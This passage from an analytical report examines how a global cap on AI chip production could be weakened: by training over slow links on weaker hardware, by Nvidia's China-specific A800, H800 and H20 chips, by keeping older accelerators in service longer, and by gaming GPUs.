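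A single chip has far too little memory for a training step, which needs room for gradients and the optimiser's running records as well as the weights. This is why a 70-billion-parameter model took up 35 RTX 5090s in the earlier calculation. Developers divide the model between chips, which adds another kind of traffic. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that chips in the same server usually handle the heaviest exchanges, at hundreds of gigabytes per second, and the network between servers carries the rest at tens of gigabytes per second. Over a home connection, exchanging the gradients of a model with only billions of parameters takes tens of minutes, while a step in a data centre can take less than a second.

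The chips in a training run work in step, so one broken chip can stop all the others. Meta's Llama 3 405B trained on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Avraham and colleagues attribute most of them to faults in the chips or their memory. Matching those H100s would take about 77,000 RTX 5090s, and if each card failed as often as an H100 did, the run would be interrupted about every 40 minutes. Operators save the model regularly, keep spare machines ready and restart after an interruption, but every chip loses time with each restart.

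### Training over slow links

Several groups have tried to train models on computers connected over the internet. Their results are the best available test of how much slow links hinder training, although a company avoiding a cap would probably put its weaker chips in a building with a decent network.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) starts with the naive method, in which every machine exchanges its full gradient after every step. A home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so sending and receiving its gradients at 32 bits per parameter would take about 8 days per step. Over the 235,000 steps of a full training run, communication alone would take about 5,000 years.

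The most important remedy is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In experiments, sites trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. For the DeepSeek-V3 example, that still leaves about ten years of data transfer. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones would cut this to around 15 months, if the two reductions multiply. Other methods send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange.

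The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. In results cited by Epoch AI, going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, which is a splitting factor of about 0.67 in the cost formula given earlier. If efficiency kept falling at the same rate, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a run at one site. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and nobody has tested it near that scale.

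The losses therefore look tolerable for a developer with a few sites but severe for one with thousands of separate machines. Three pretraining runs show what people have managed in practice.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Total FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 5 × 10^23 | Up to 20 groups at a time, usually of 8 B200s |
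| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | About 60 outside machines at a time, mostly with gaming or workstation cards, plus the organiser's own |

(The Covenant-72B total comes from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.)

When Epoch AI published its review in December 2025, the largest collaborative training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than xAI's Grok 4, which used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Covenant-72B was already under way. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest such run, but it did not close the gap. Pluralis-8B came later and was much smaller.

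Covenant-72B shows that communication can take up very little of a run's time. Each group trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model that the software had compressed more than 146-fold. The chips were therefore calculating 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% in INTELLECT-1, even though the model was seven times as large. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text.

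That is a respectable result, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training methods. The comparison therefore cannot show how much computation the slow links wasted. It also doesn't test weak chips, because each participant had to supply at least eight B200s, the kind of chip a cap would count.

Pluralis-8B is much closer to the case that matters for a cap, because its organisers, Pluralis Research, deliberately excluded the most powerful data-centre chips. Of the 330 machines that outsiders contributed, 55% had RTX 4090s or 5090s, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a related data-centre card. Each machine held only a few of the model's layers, so no card had to hold the whole model. The machines compressed the results they passed on by a factor of 100. Every 20 steps, they averaged only 5% of their parameters,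 and they kept working while they did so.

Over 40 days, the run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak speed as a comparable run on a cluster of H100s. In the stages that relied mostly on outsiders, the cards reached about 20% of their peak speed. In the earlier table of break-even prices, with 5090s at the same 20% utilisation and B300s at 40%, a B300 would have to cost $199,000 before training on the 5090s became cheaper.

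A single company with its own network could probably do better than 20%, because its machines would not keep joining and leaving. But other details of the run make gaming cards look more capable than they are. The machines' combined peak speed was only about that of 40 H100s, and Pluralis supplied at least 30% of it, including the first and last stages, which it always ran itself. The median contributor's computer had 504 gigabytes of main memory, so many of these cards were probably in rented servers rather than in people's homes. The model's losses stayed close to those of a reference run in a single cluster, but the reference used the same compression, so the comparison does not show whether compression made the model worse.

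Memory is a separate obstacle, because DiLoCo requires each site to hold and update the entire model. This is why participants in Covenant-72B needed eight large accelerators. One solution is to split up the model, as Pluralis did. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes another, in which each card updates only some of the specialised parts of a model. This method worked on 16 separate L40S cards with 48 gigabytes each, but the model had only 2 billion parameters.

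Epoch AI thinks much larger training runs over the internet are technically feasible, but that gathering enough hardware is the harder problem. These runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier training about fivefold, so internet runs would catch up after five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) adds that training with less communication doesn't reduce the computation a model needs, and that the largest companies can adopt any useful method themselves.

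Distance alone is a smaller problem than the internet results suggest. A company with enough money can lay its own fibre. Epoch AI's design for a training run across 23 sites in the United States includes a network that would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The step time would rise by no more than 5%. But that design uses racks of leading chips with many fast network ports, and better fibre between sites would not speed up an RTX 5090's slow connection to its host.

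### Reinforcement learning is partly inference

After pretraining, developers now use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning. The model tries to solve problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference and can be split across machines as easily as chatbot requests, but updating the model from the scores is training and needs chips with fast links.

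In INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues updated the model's weights on a trusted cluster, while volunteers' computers around the world generated the answers used for training. In each round, they produced 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems in mathematics and programming. Other machines checked that the volunteers had used the right model. The trusted cluster then updated the weights and sent out the new version. Sending the 62 gigabytes took 14 minutes on average.

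During those 14 minutes, the volunteers kept working with older weights, so their answers came from a model at least two rounds out of date. In earlier trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a delay of up to four rounds made no visible difference to learning, which suggested that this was harmless. Pretraining over the internet has no such easy way to keep computing during communication.

Writing answers took about 4.5 times as many operations as updating the model, so inference made up more than 80% of the run's computation. This is partly because the system discards any group of answers that all received the same score, since the model can't learn from them, and generates more. Inference's share of chip time may be even higher because, as Epoch AI points out, memory bandwidth limits how fast chips can write answers, so each operation takes longer than it does when updating the model.

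INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that the division of labour works than that it produces a good model. The finished model scored 78.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 76.6% for QwQ-32B, and did slightly worse at following instructions. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B overall, though they say reinforcement learning methods in general may be the cause. It is also unclear how much of the work gaming cards did. Jaghouar and colleagues say such cards can generate the answers, but some volunteers had full servers of H100s, and at 16 bits the model is too large for any single gaming card.

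Larger models would be harder to train this way. The 8-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes. Sending them at the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved would take almost four hours, or about ten rounds of training, which is well beyond the delays the team tested. The same transfer takes 80 seconds on a 100-gigabit connection between data centres, so a company's main difficulty would probably be fitting the model onto weak cards rather than transferring it.

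This also complicates Scher and Thiergart's idea of letting groups of chips run models while keeping their outside links too slow for training. A group that generates answers for reinforcement learning sends out only text, as a chatbot does. However, it would need a steady supply of new weights, which a limit on incoming traffic could cut off.

### What weaker hardware could take over

Serving customers with small and medium-sized models moves to weaker hardware most easily, particularly when the answers are long. Generating synthetic training data and reinforcement learning attempts is much the same task, but slow cards matter less because nobody is waiting for a reply. Small experiments that fit on one card can move too. Developers would keep leading chips for pretraining, the update step in reinforcement learning, running their largest models, and probably long prompts.

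Companies could therefore expand frontier training under a cap even if nobody pretrains a frontier model on weak hardware. For example, a company might have 100,000 B300s, use 30,000 for pretraining and 70,000 for inference of all kinds, and be unable to buy more because of the cap (the numbers are invented). If it moved half of its inference to other hardware, it would free 35,000 B300s and could increase the number used for pretraining from 30,000 to 65,000.

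Doing that with gaming cards would be expensive and hard to hide. At the decode speeds calculated above, replacing 35,000 B300s takes about 290,000 RTX 5090s, which draw 265 megawatts, compared with 67 for the B300s. The company would need somewhere to put the cards, and its models would have to fit on them. It would also pay more per token unless the cap had pushed the price of a B300 above roughly $58,000. But it might accept a loss on inference to free up chips for pretraining, since it could not get more any other way. Once it had moved all its inference to other hardware, its pretraining capacity could grow only as fast as the cap allowed.

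## Chinese purchases of A800, H800 and H20 chips as evidence of substitution

Chinese AI companies have already had to decide which work to give to weaker chips. US rules have kept Nvidia's best chips from them since October 2022, and Nvidia twice responded by designing chips that fell just outside the rules. Its Chinese customers bought a million or more of one of these, the H20. This episode is the closest thing to a test of how manufacturers and buyers respond when some chips are restricted and slightly different ones are not.

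| Chip | Sold to China | TPP | Speed of links to other chips | Memory bandwidth | What the rule limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Until October 2023 | 4,992 | Under 600 GB/s | 2.04 TB/s | Links |
| H800 | March to October 2023 | 15,824 | Under 600 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Links |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025; under licence from August 2025 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | About 4 TB/s | Arithmetic speed |
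| H200 | Under licence from February 2026 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | Mainly the number sold |

(The first two rows assume that the A800 and H800 kept the arithmetic and memory of the A100 and H100, from which Nvidia derived them.)

### Slower links in the A800 and H800

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 7 October 2022 restricted a chip only if both its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second and its processing performance, in the measure later called TPP, was at least 4,800 (300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits). Traffic between a chip and its memory did not count toward the 600-gigabyte threshold, so the rule did not limit memory bandwidth.

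A manufacturer could avoid the rule by keeping a chip below either of two limits, one on arithmetic speed and one on link speed. The A100 was only 4% over the arithmetic limit, but an H100 would have had to give up 70% of its arithmetic speed. Slower links were a much smaller loss for the customer. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800, an A100 with slower links, and in March 2023 announced the H800, an H100 with the same change. To comply, the H800's links had to be at least a third slower than the H100's, which ran at 900 gigabytes per second.

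Buyers could still do almost everything with the H800. A model that fits on one chip runs as fast on an H800 as on an H100. Exchanging data between chips during training takes longer, but the best-known result suggests that a good engineering team can cope. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report, as cited by IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank). Since the run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the chips must have averaged at least 28% of their 16-bit peak. That figure somewhat overstates how fully the chips were used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip is faster.

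DeepSeek's cluster counts as 2,048 H100-equivalents, the same as if it had consisted of H100s, so V3 is poor evidence about weak hardware. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's difficulty had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

### Slower arithmetic in the H20

The second rule, of October 2023, removed the limit on links between chips. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that limit, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the US government told Nvidia to stop exporting the H800 at once.

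The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the link limit with a restriction on data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or higher. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For example, if Nvidia had divided the H100 design into four equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 3,956, below the main limit, but the same high density as the H100.

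Exporters of chips in a tier below these limits had to notify the government and wait up to 25 days for an answer. The tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia's Chinese sales fell sharply at first. China had provided as much as a quarter of the company's data-centre revenue, but by February 2024 that share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage, and Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia expected about the same for the next three months. Many of the customers then returned to buy the H20.

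The H20 performs 148 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 15% of the H100's speed, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just 1.3% below the start of the lower tier. At that TPP, a chip also needs a die larger than 740 square millimetres to keep its density under 3.2. The H100's die is 814 square millimetres, so an H100 slowed to that TPP passes, with a density of about 2.9. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, well above the old limit, which was allowed because the new rule no longer restricted link speed.

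The rule also did not limit memory bandwidth. IFP, citing a November 2023 analysis by SemiAnalysis, says the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Since memory bandwidth usually limits decode speed, that advantage implies the H20 has a bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second. At that bandwidth, the H20 can do only 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, compared with 295 for the H100.

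An H20 could generate at most 65 tokens per second for one user of the earlier example model, whose 16-bit weights take up 62 gigabytes, while an H100 could generate at most 54. But reading a 4,000-token prompt would take the H20 at least 1.7 seconds, compared with a quarter of a second for the H100. Even an RTX 5090 is faster than the H20 at prefill.

Serving many users at once also erodes the H20's decoding lead over the H100. If the model's weights take up 4 bits each and the arithmetic runs at 16 bits, the H20 can produce at most about 2,400 tokens per second, however many users it serves. An H100 produces about 2,700 with 64 users, the most its memory can hold assuming 1 gigabyte each. But IFP gives the H20's average price as roughly $12,000, less than half the price of an H100, so the H20 still does more decoding per dollar.

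Training on H20s is possible but expensive. Counting only purchase price, the H20 would match the H100 on arithmetic per dollar only if an H100 cost $80,000. However, the H20 has fast links, so a company with enough of them can make them work together, which is much harder with gaming cards. IFP thinks Tencent may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model this way, using about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that would have taken 68 days on 10,000 H20s, or on about 1,500 H100s. The evidence is thin, consisting of an independent analysis and a Tencent code repository that mentions H20s. The repository's instructions cover only fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model.

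### How many H20s Chinese companies bought

Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024, and roughly a million were in China by April 2025, according to IFP. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least another $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. IFP was campaigning to block those orders, and its figures come from press reports and analysts, but Nvidia reported sales on a similar scale in its accounts.

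Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion between late January and 9 April 2025, when the US government began requiring an export licence. At the same price, that is about 380,000 chips in ten weeks. Nvidia could not ship a further $2.5 billion worth, about 210,000 chips, that quarter. Some of the chips sold in early 2025 were probably already included in IFP's figure of one million, and others belonged to the $16 billion order, so total deliveries up to April 2025 were between 1 and 1.4 million.

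A million H20s are equivalent to 150,000 H100s in peak arithmetic performance but 1.2 million in memory bandwidth, so the amount of capacity that Chinese purchases represent depends heavily on the measure used.

### From the H20 licence to the H200

The government stopped H20 sales to China without changing the 2023 thresholds. According to a note added to IFP's article, Nvidia disclosed that the government had invoked a separate rule on supercomputers, which covers a cluster of about 2,700 H20s in a space of 41,600 cubic feet. To stay below that size, the buyers of the $16 billion order would have had to split the chips among nearly 500 clusters. IFP considered this implausible because companies prefer large clusters, especially for training. Splitting up the chips would hinder inference much less than training, so the size of the order doesn't by itself show how the buyers planned to use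 them.

The government relented in August 2025 and licensed some H20 sales. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from them, enough to buy 5,000 chips at the earlier price.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed and somewhat more memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The H200 is well within the rule's speed and bandwidth limits, so the conditions of sale matter more. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before export, and the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers.

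Two further conditions make it difficult to sell chips designed for China, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20. The rule covers only chips that were already commercially available in the United States when it appeared. It also limits exports of each product to half of what US customers have received, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) estimated that the quota would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s, assuming that 85% of the roughly two million Nvidia had sold went to US customers. Including AMD's comparable chip raised the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also used the 890,000 figure and calculated that these chips would increase China's total processing power by more than 250% over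 its projected level for 2026.

Few of these sales seem to have gone ahead. In February 2026 the US government licensed small quantities for particular Chinese customers, but Nvidia had no revenue from the programme at that point. Nvidia then assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its forecast for the quarter to July 2026. This is partly because the Chinese government has discouraged purchases. CNAS cites reports that Chinese customs officials told agents the H200 could not enter the country, and that the authorities told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. The US government also collects a 25% import tariff on each sale, which makes the chips less attractive.

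### What the purchases can and cannot establish

A manufacturer can adapt quickly to a threshold. The H800 appeared five months after the first rule, and Nvidia was making H20s in large numbers the year after the second. Large customers will also buy hundreds of thousands of a much weaker chip if it performs well on a task they need.

These purchases are much weaker evidence about the hardware a cap would leave out. The A800, H800 and H20 are all AI accelerators with HBM, fast links and Nvidia's software, and any sensible boundary around AI accelerators would include them. A developer could replace H100s with H20s without rewriting much code or having to make 100,000 gaming cards work together.

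It is also unclear how many H20s replaced better chips. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the H20 was a better buy than the H100 whenever the H100 cost more than about $10,000, so a Chinese company with a popular chatbot might have wanted some H20s even if H100s had been freely available. H20 orders also jumped because Chinese companies were adopting DeepSeek's models, according to a February 2025 Reuters report cited by IFP. These companies needed chips for new work and bought the best ones they could legally get.

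Nvidia's accounts are ambiguous evidence about demand for the H20 outside China. When Nvidia lost the Chinese market for the chip in April 2025, it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. If customers elsewhere had been eager for cheap memory bandwidth, Nvidia could presumably have sold them the chips and avoided much of that loss. But it may have preferred not to undercut its own leading products, and some of the charge was for orders to suppliers rather than finished chips.

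Stockpiling probably inflated H20 sales in early 2025. Reports of a coming restriction on the chip were already circulating, and buyers had seen the H800 disappear with almost no notice. News of planned limits on high-bandwidth memory had similarly leaked nearly six months before they took effect, and IFP reports that Huawei bought a year's supply in that time. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the immediate start of its 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. When buyers stockpile, one year's sales include chips that will meet the next year's demand.

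Smuggling makes it harder to tell what the H20s were for. A developer with H100s, whether smuggled in or rented abroad, could train on those and run its finished models on H20s. A developer without H100s would have to use H20s for both. The two might place the same order, but only the second would have moved its training to weaker hardware.

The H200 shows how much purchases depend on politics. Chinese companies bought many H20s when they were legal, yet seem to have bought very few H200s, which are better for every kind of AI work. Beijing's instructions account for some of this restraint, and expected supplies of Huawei's chips may too, but sales figures don't show how much each contributed.

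### Redesign and prices under a global cap

Nvidia could sell as many H20s as it liked because the 2023 rule limited the performance of each chip, not the total sold. Under a global cap, redesigning a chip would help only if the cap's threshold excluded the new chip or its unit of counting favoured it. A cap that counted only chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 would not limit H20s at all. A cap on total peak arithmetic would count them but still favour them, because it would ignore memory bandwidth. An allowance of 150,000 H100e could be used for 150,000 H100s or a million H20s, and the H20s would have eight times as much memory bandwidth in total. A manufacturer whose customers mostly run models would therefore have a strong reason to choose the H20s.

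A binding cap would make chips below the limit easier to produce than they were in 2024, because it would free some manufacturing capacity. Nvidia was short of capacity in 2024, and IFP argued that every H20 used capacity that could have gone to a leading chip for another customer. Shortages persisted into 2026. CNAS reports that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short of demand and that SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, had sold its whole output for the year. Under a cap, manufacturers would also be designing for customers everywhere, so they might find it worthwhile to develop a new chip for the limit instead of slowing down an old one. However, a chip like the H20 needs HBM and advanced packaging, which come from few suppliers, so inspectors would have a good chance of noticing large-scale production.

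The prices that Chinese buyers paid would not apply under a global cap, because no unrestricted market would remain to hold prices down. Suppose the H100 rose to $60,000 (an invented figure). On purchase price alone, an H20 would be worth about $9,000 to a company training models, but up to $72,000 to one decoding for a single user at a time. Companies running models would outbid those training them, so the H20 would no longer be cheap.

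Regulators might also respond more slowly under an international agreement, because governments would probably need longer to amend it than one agency needs to amend its own rules. The United States took a year to stop the H800 and about 18 months to stop the H20. The January 2026 approach of admitting only existing products would prevent this kind of redesign without requiring regulators to foresee every new chip. Its sales quota would be harder to copy, because it depends on how many chips US customers buy without a limit, and a global cap would limit those purchases too.

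## Older data-centre accelerators kept in service

The A800, H800 and H20 were all newly made chips, so a global cap could have counted them. It would not touch the installed stock, the accelerators already running in data centres when it took effect. That stock changes each year with output and retirements:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + new chips − retired chips

Retirements have so far had little effect on total computing capacity, because new chips add far more than retirements remove. Manufacturers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025 but less than 0.3 million in 2022, so scrapping every chip sold in 2022 would have offset about eight days of 2025 sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator deliveries, therefore does not subtract retired chips.

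Service life would matter much more under a cap on chip production. Suppose factories are allowed to make 10 million H100-equivalents a year (an invented figure) and each chip lasts four years. The stock eventually settles at 40 million. If owners keep their chips running for six years, it settles at 60 million without anyone breaking the cap.

### Size and age of the stock

Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were operating if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, or 12 million if they take two.

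Most of the stock is very young. The table groups the quarterly sales in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* by year.

| Year of sale | H100e sold | Share of the total | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | 1% | A100 |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 6% | H100 |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 27% | H100, H200 |
| 2025 | 13.1 million | 66% | B200, B300, Google's TPU v6e |

(The 2025 figure includes about 3.5 million for the last quarter, which is the 20 million total minus sales up to September. Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits, which makes a B300 worth about 2.5 H100e instead of the 2.3 it is worth at 16 bits.)

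Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* attributes roughly 40% of the world's computing speed at the end of 2025 to 3.4 million B200s and B300s in Nvidia's large systems. This generation began shipping only in late 2024.

The A100 and its Chinese version, the A800, make up very little of the total computing power sold. Nvidia sold about a million of them in 2022 and 2023, equal to 0.32 million H100e, or 2% of sales up to September 2025. The data leave out A100s sold between June 2020, when Nvidia first shipped the chip, and the end of 2021. Even if Nvidia sold them at the 2022 rate throughout that period, A100s would make up only about 4%. Adding all other accelerators about as fast as the A100 or slower, including newer ones, brings the share to around 9%. That group includes the H20, Google's TPU v5e and Huawei's Ascend 910B.

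The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Multiplying the September 2025 total by 2.6 gives about 43 million H100e sold by September 2026, and adding up quarterly sales at the slower rate gives 44 million. If chips start operating one quarter after they are sold, about 33 million would have been operating by then. These totals are extrapolations, but Broadcom's sales are consistent with them. It shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 0.8 million for the same quarter of 2025. On these figures, the A100s sold since 2022 now make up less than 1% of the stock.

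### Why companies retire accelerators

Older chips use more electricity for the same work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers rose 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of newer chips, which gives a rough idea of how fast an old machine falls behind in efficiency. Electricity costs alone would seldom justify retiring an A100, however, because one that is already paid for still does useful work far more cheaply than a new B300.

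Limited data-centre capacity is often the stronger reason to replace older accelerators. One megawatt can run about 1,600 A100s, which provide as much computing power as 500 H100s, or about 530 B300s, which provide as much as 1,200. A company that cannot get more power may therefore replace working chips with better ones.

How soon it does so depends on the price of the new chips. The earlier cost calculations assumed $1,500 per kilowatt per year for hosting. If scarcity pushed that to about $4,500, an A100 would cost as much per useful operation to run as a B300 costs to buy and run, and above that price the owner should replace it. If a cap raised the price of a B300 from $40,000 to $100,000, the A100 would be worth keeping until hosting reached about $10,000. (Both thresholds assume 40% utilisation and an A100 with no resale value.)

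A cap would probably also make data-centre space cheaper. Companies are building data centres for chips that would never arrive under a cap, and they could fill some of the empty racks with hardware they had planned to throw away.

Hardware failures are harder to postpone. Meta's Llama 3 405B training run averaged about one interruption per H100 every six years. The rate of permanent chip loss must be lower, because many interruptions don't destroy a chip and some are unrelated to the chips. But that run used fairly new hardware under heavy load, so it doesn't show how often chips fail in their fifth or sixth year. Owners can repair servers with parts from dead ones, though each such repair leaves them with fewer machines.

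Software support also ends eventually, as manufacturers stop updating the programs that control old chips and developers write for newer designs. The A100, for example, has no circuits for the 8-bit floating-point numbers that many newer models use. High prices can make it worthwhile for a company with 50,000 old accelerators to pay engineers to keep the software working, but this is less likely for someone with fifty.

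### Evidence from the 2026 shortage

Epoch AI acknowledges that the lifespan of three to six years cited earlier is disputed. Company accounts can't settle the question, because depreciation spreads a chip's cost over an assumed number of years, and a chip with no remaining book value can still be rented out.

Rental prices are better evidence. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% that year. By October, the H100 was renting for $2.82 an hour, according to the index cited earlier. Hosting and electricity cost about 35 cents per hour of use, so the owner of a working H100 has a strong reason to keep it in service.

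If an A100 rented for the same price per unit of speed, it would bring in about 89 cents an hour, enough to cover its hosting and electricity even if customers used it only one hour in eight. That rate is hypothetical, and renters might well demand a discount for an old chip with less memory, but the price would have to fall a long way before switching the chip off made sense.

In the largest deal for older hardware, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100e, and part of its successor, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists 200,000 chips of the H100's generation at Colossus 1. The deal also shows that a leading developer will pay heavily for chips a generation behind the newest. It is weaker evidence about A100s, which are another generation older.

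Air Street Press, which belongs to an investment firm, tracks the use of older accelerators indirectly by counting how often research papers name each chip. It projects 15,327 mentions of the A100 in 2026, almost the same as in 2025 and more than for the H100 and H200 together. Mentions of the A100's predecessor, the V100, fell by 34%, and those of the still older P100 by 36%. This suggests that researchers still widely use the six-year-old A100, but that the shortage has not stopped its predecessors from falling out of use. However, papers appear months after the work, and universities may keep hardware longer than cloud companies do.

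The same index tracks only 41,208 A100s in large clusters, compared with 460,904 chips of the H100's generation. It covers only about 4% of the A100s Nvidia has sold since 2022, so the low count doesn't mean that companies have scrapped most of them. Many of the untracked A100s are probably in ordinary cloud data centres that don't publish an inventory.

All of this comes from a market in which output is still growing quickly. Owners who expect plenty of better chips next year may not bother to repair old ones. Under a cap they would expect few, so they would probably keep chips in service longer than they do now. Five companies would make most of these decisions, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

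### How much capacity two more years would preserve

Suppose a cap takes effect at the start of 2027 and owners respond by keeping every accelerator for six years instead of four. If cumulative sales grow 2.6-fold during 2026, they will reach 52 million H100e by the end of the year, including 32 million sold that year. The next table excludes chips made under the cap and assumes that all chips sold in the same year retire together, so chips sold in 2022 retire at the end of 2026, or at the end of 2028 with the extension.

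| End of year | Still running with a four-year life | Still running with a six-year life | Capacity preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 51.7 million H100e | 52.0 million | 0.3 million |
| 2027 | 50.4 million | 52.0 million | 1.6 million |
| 2028 | 45.1 million | 51.7 million | 6.6 million |
| 2029 | 32.0 million | 50.4 million | 18.4 million |
| 2030 | 0 | 45.1 million | 45.1 million |
| 2031 | 0 | 32.0 million | 32.0 million |

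In the cap's first year, the extension preserves only about 3% of the stock, because few chips are old enough to retire. By the end of 2030, it preserves almost everything that is left. With a cap of 10 million H100e a year, the world would then have 85 million H100e instead of 40 million.

Real retirements would be more gradual. If 5% of the remaining chips broke beyond repair each year (another invented figure), the capacity preserved at the end of 2030 would fall from 45 million to about 37 million. The 2026 estimate affects this result more than the failure rate does, because the chips it covers make up over 60% of the stock. Those chips are mostly B200s, B300s or others of similar efficiency. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no sales of the next generation, Rubin, by July 2026. The old accelerators of 2030 would therefore be much better than the A100s that companies retire today.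 If a cap also slowed the development of new chips, companies would have less reason to replace their old ones.

Keeping older accelerators in service longer only slows the decline in capacity. In the table, the total never rises above the 52 million H100e that existed before the cap. Owners would add capacity only by bringing back chips they had already retired, and few of those can be found. All the chips sold in 2022 come to 0.3 million H100e, so even reviving every one would add less than 1% to the stock.

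The leading AI developers could still expand and train larger models without new chips by outbidding other users to buy or rent existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. Even counting the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the leading developers probably used less than half of the world's operating capacity. Much of the rest served smaller developers or ran recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements for social media users.

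A cap on annual output would also cover new chips of older designs. Epoch AI describes A100 sales as near their end by September 2023, so almost any A100 on the market now is used. But Nvidia sold about 700,000 new H100s and H200s between January and October 2025, after the B200 had come out. A regulator would therefore need to distinguish used H200s from newly made ones.

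## Gaming GPUs and cards with added memory

Like used accelerators, new gaming GPUs could escape a production cap, because manufacturers sell them for playing games. Nvidia's two fastest, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, have the same kind of matrix-multiplication circuits as an AI accelerator. Nvidia also uses the processors from these cards in professional cards for designers and engineers. Comparing the two versions shows which of a gaming card's weaknesses are physical and which Nvidia chose.

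### Gaming, professional and data-centre versions

| Card | Processor | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links to other chips | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | AD102 | 165 | 24 GB | 1.01 | 64 GB/s | 450 W |
| RTX 6000 Ada (professional) | AD102 | 364 | 48 GB | 0.96 | 64 GB/s | 300 W |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | GB202 | 210 | 32 GB | 1.79 | 128 GB/s | 575 W |
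| RTX PRO 6000 (professional) | GB202 | 504 | 96 GB | 1.79 | 128 GB/s | 600 W |
| H100 (data centre) | GH100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| B300 (data centre) | Blackwell Ultra | 2,250 | 288 GB | 8.0 | 1,800 GB/s | 1,200 W |

(The professional figures come from Nvidia's paper on its workstation cards, and the B300's memory and link speed from a presentation by Nvidia (2025).)

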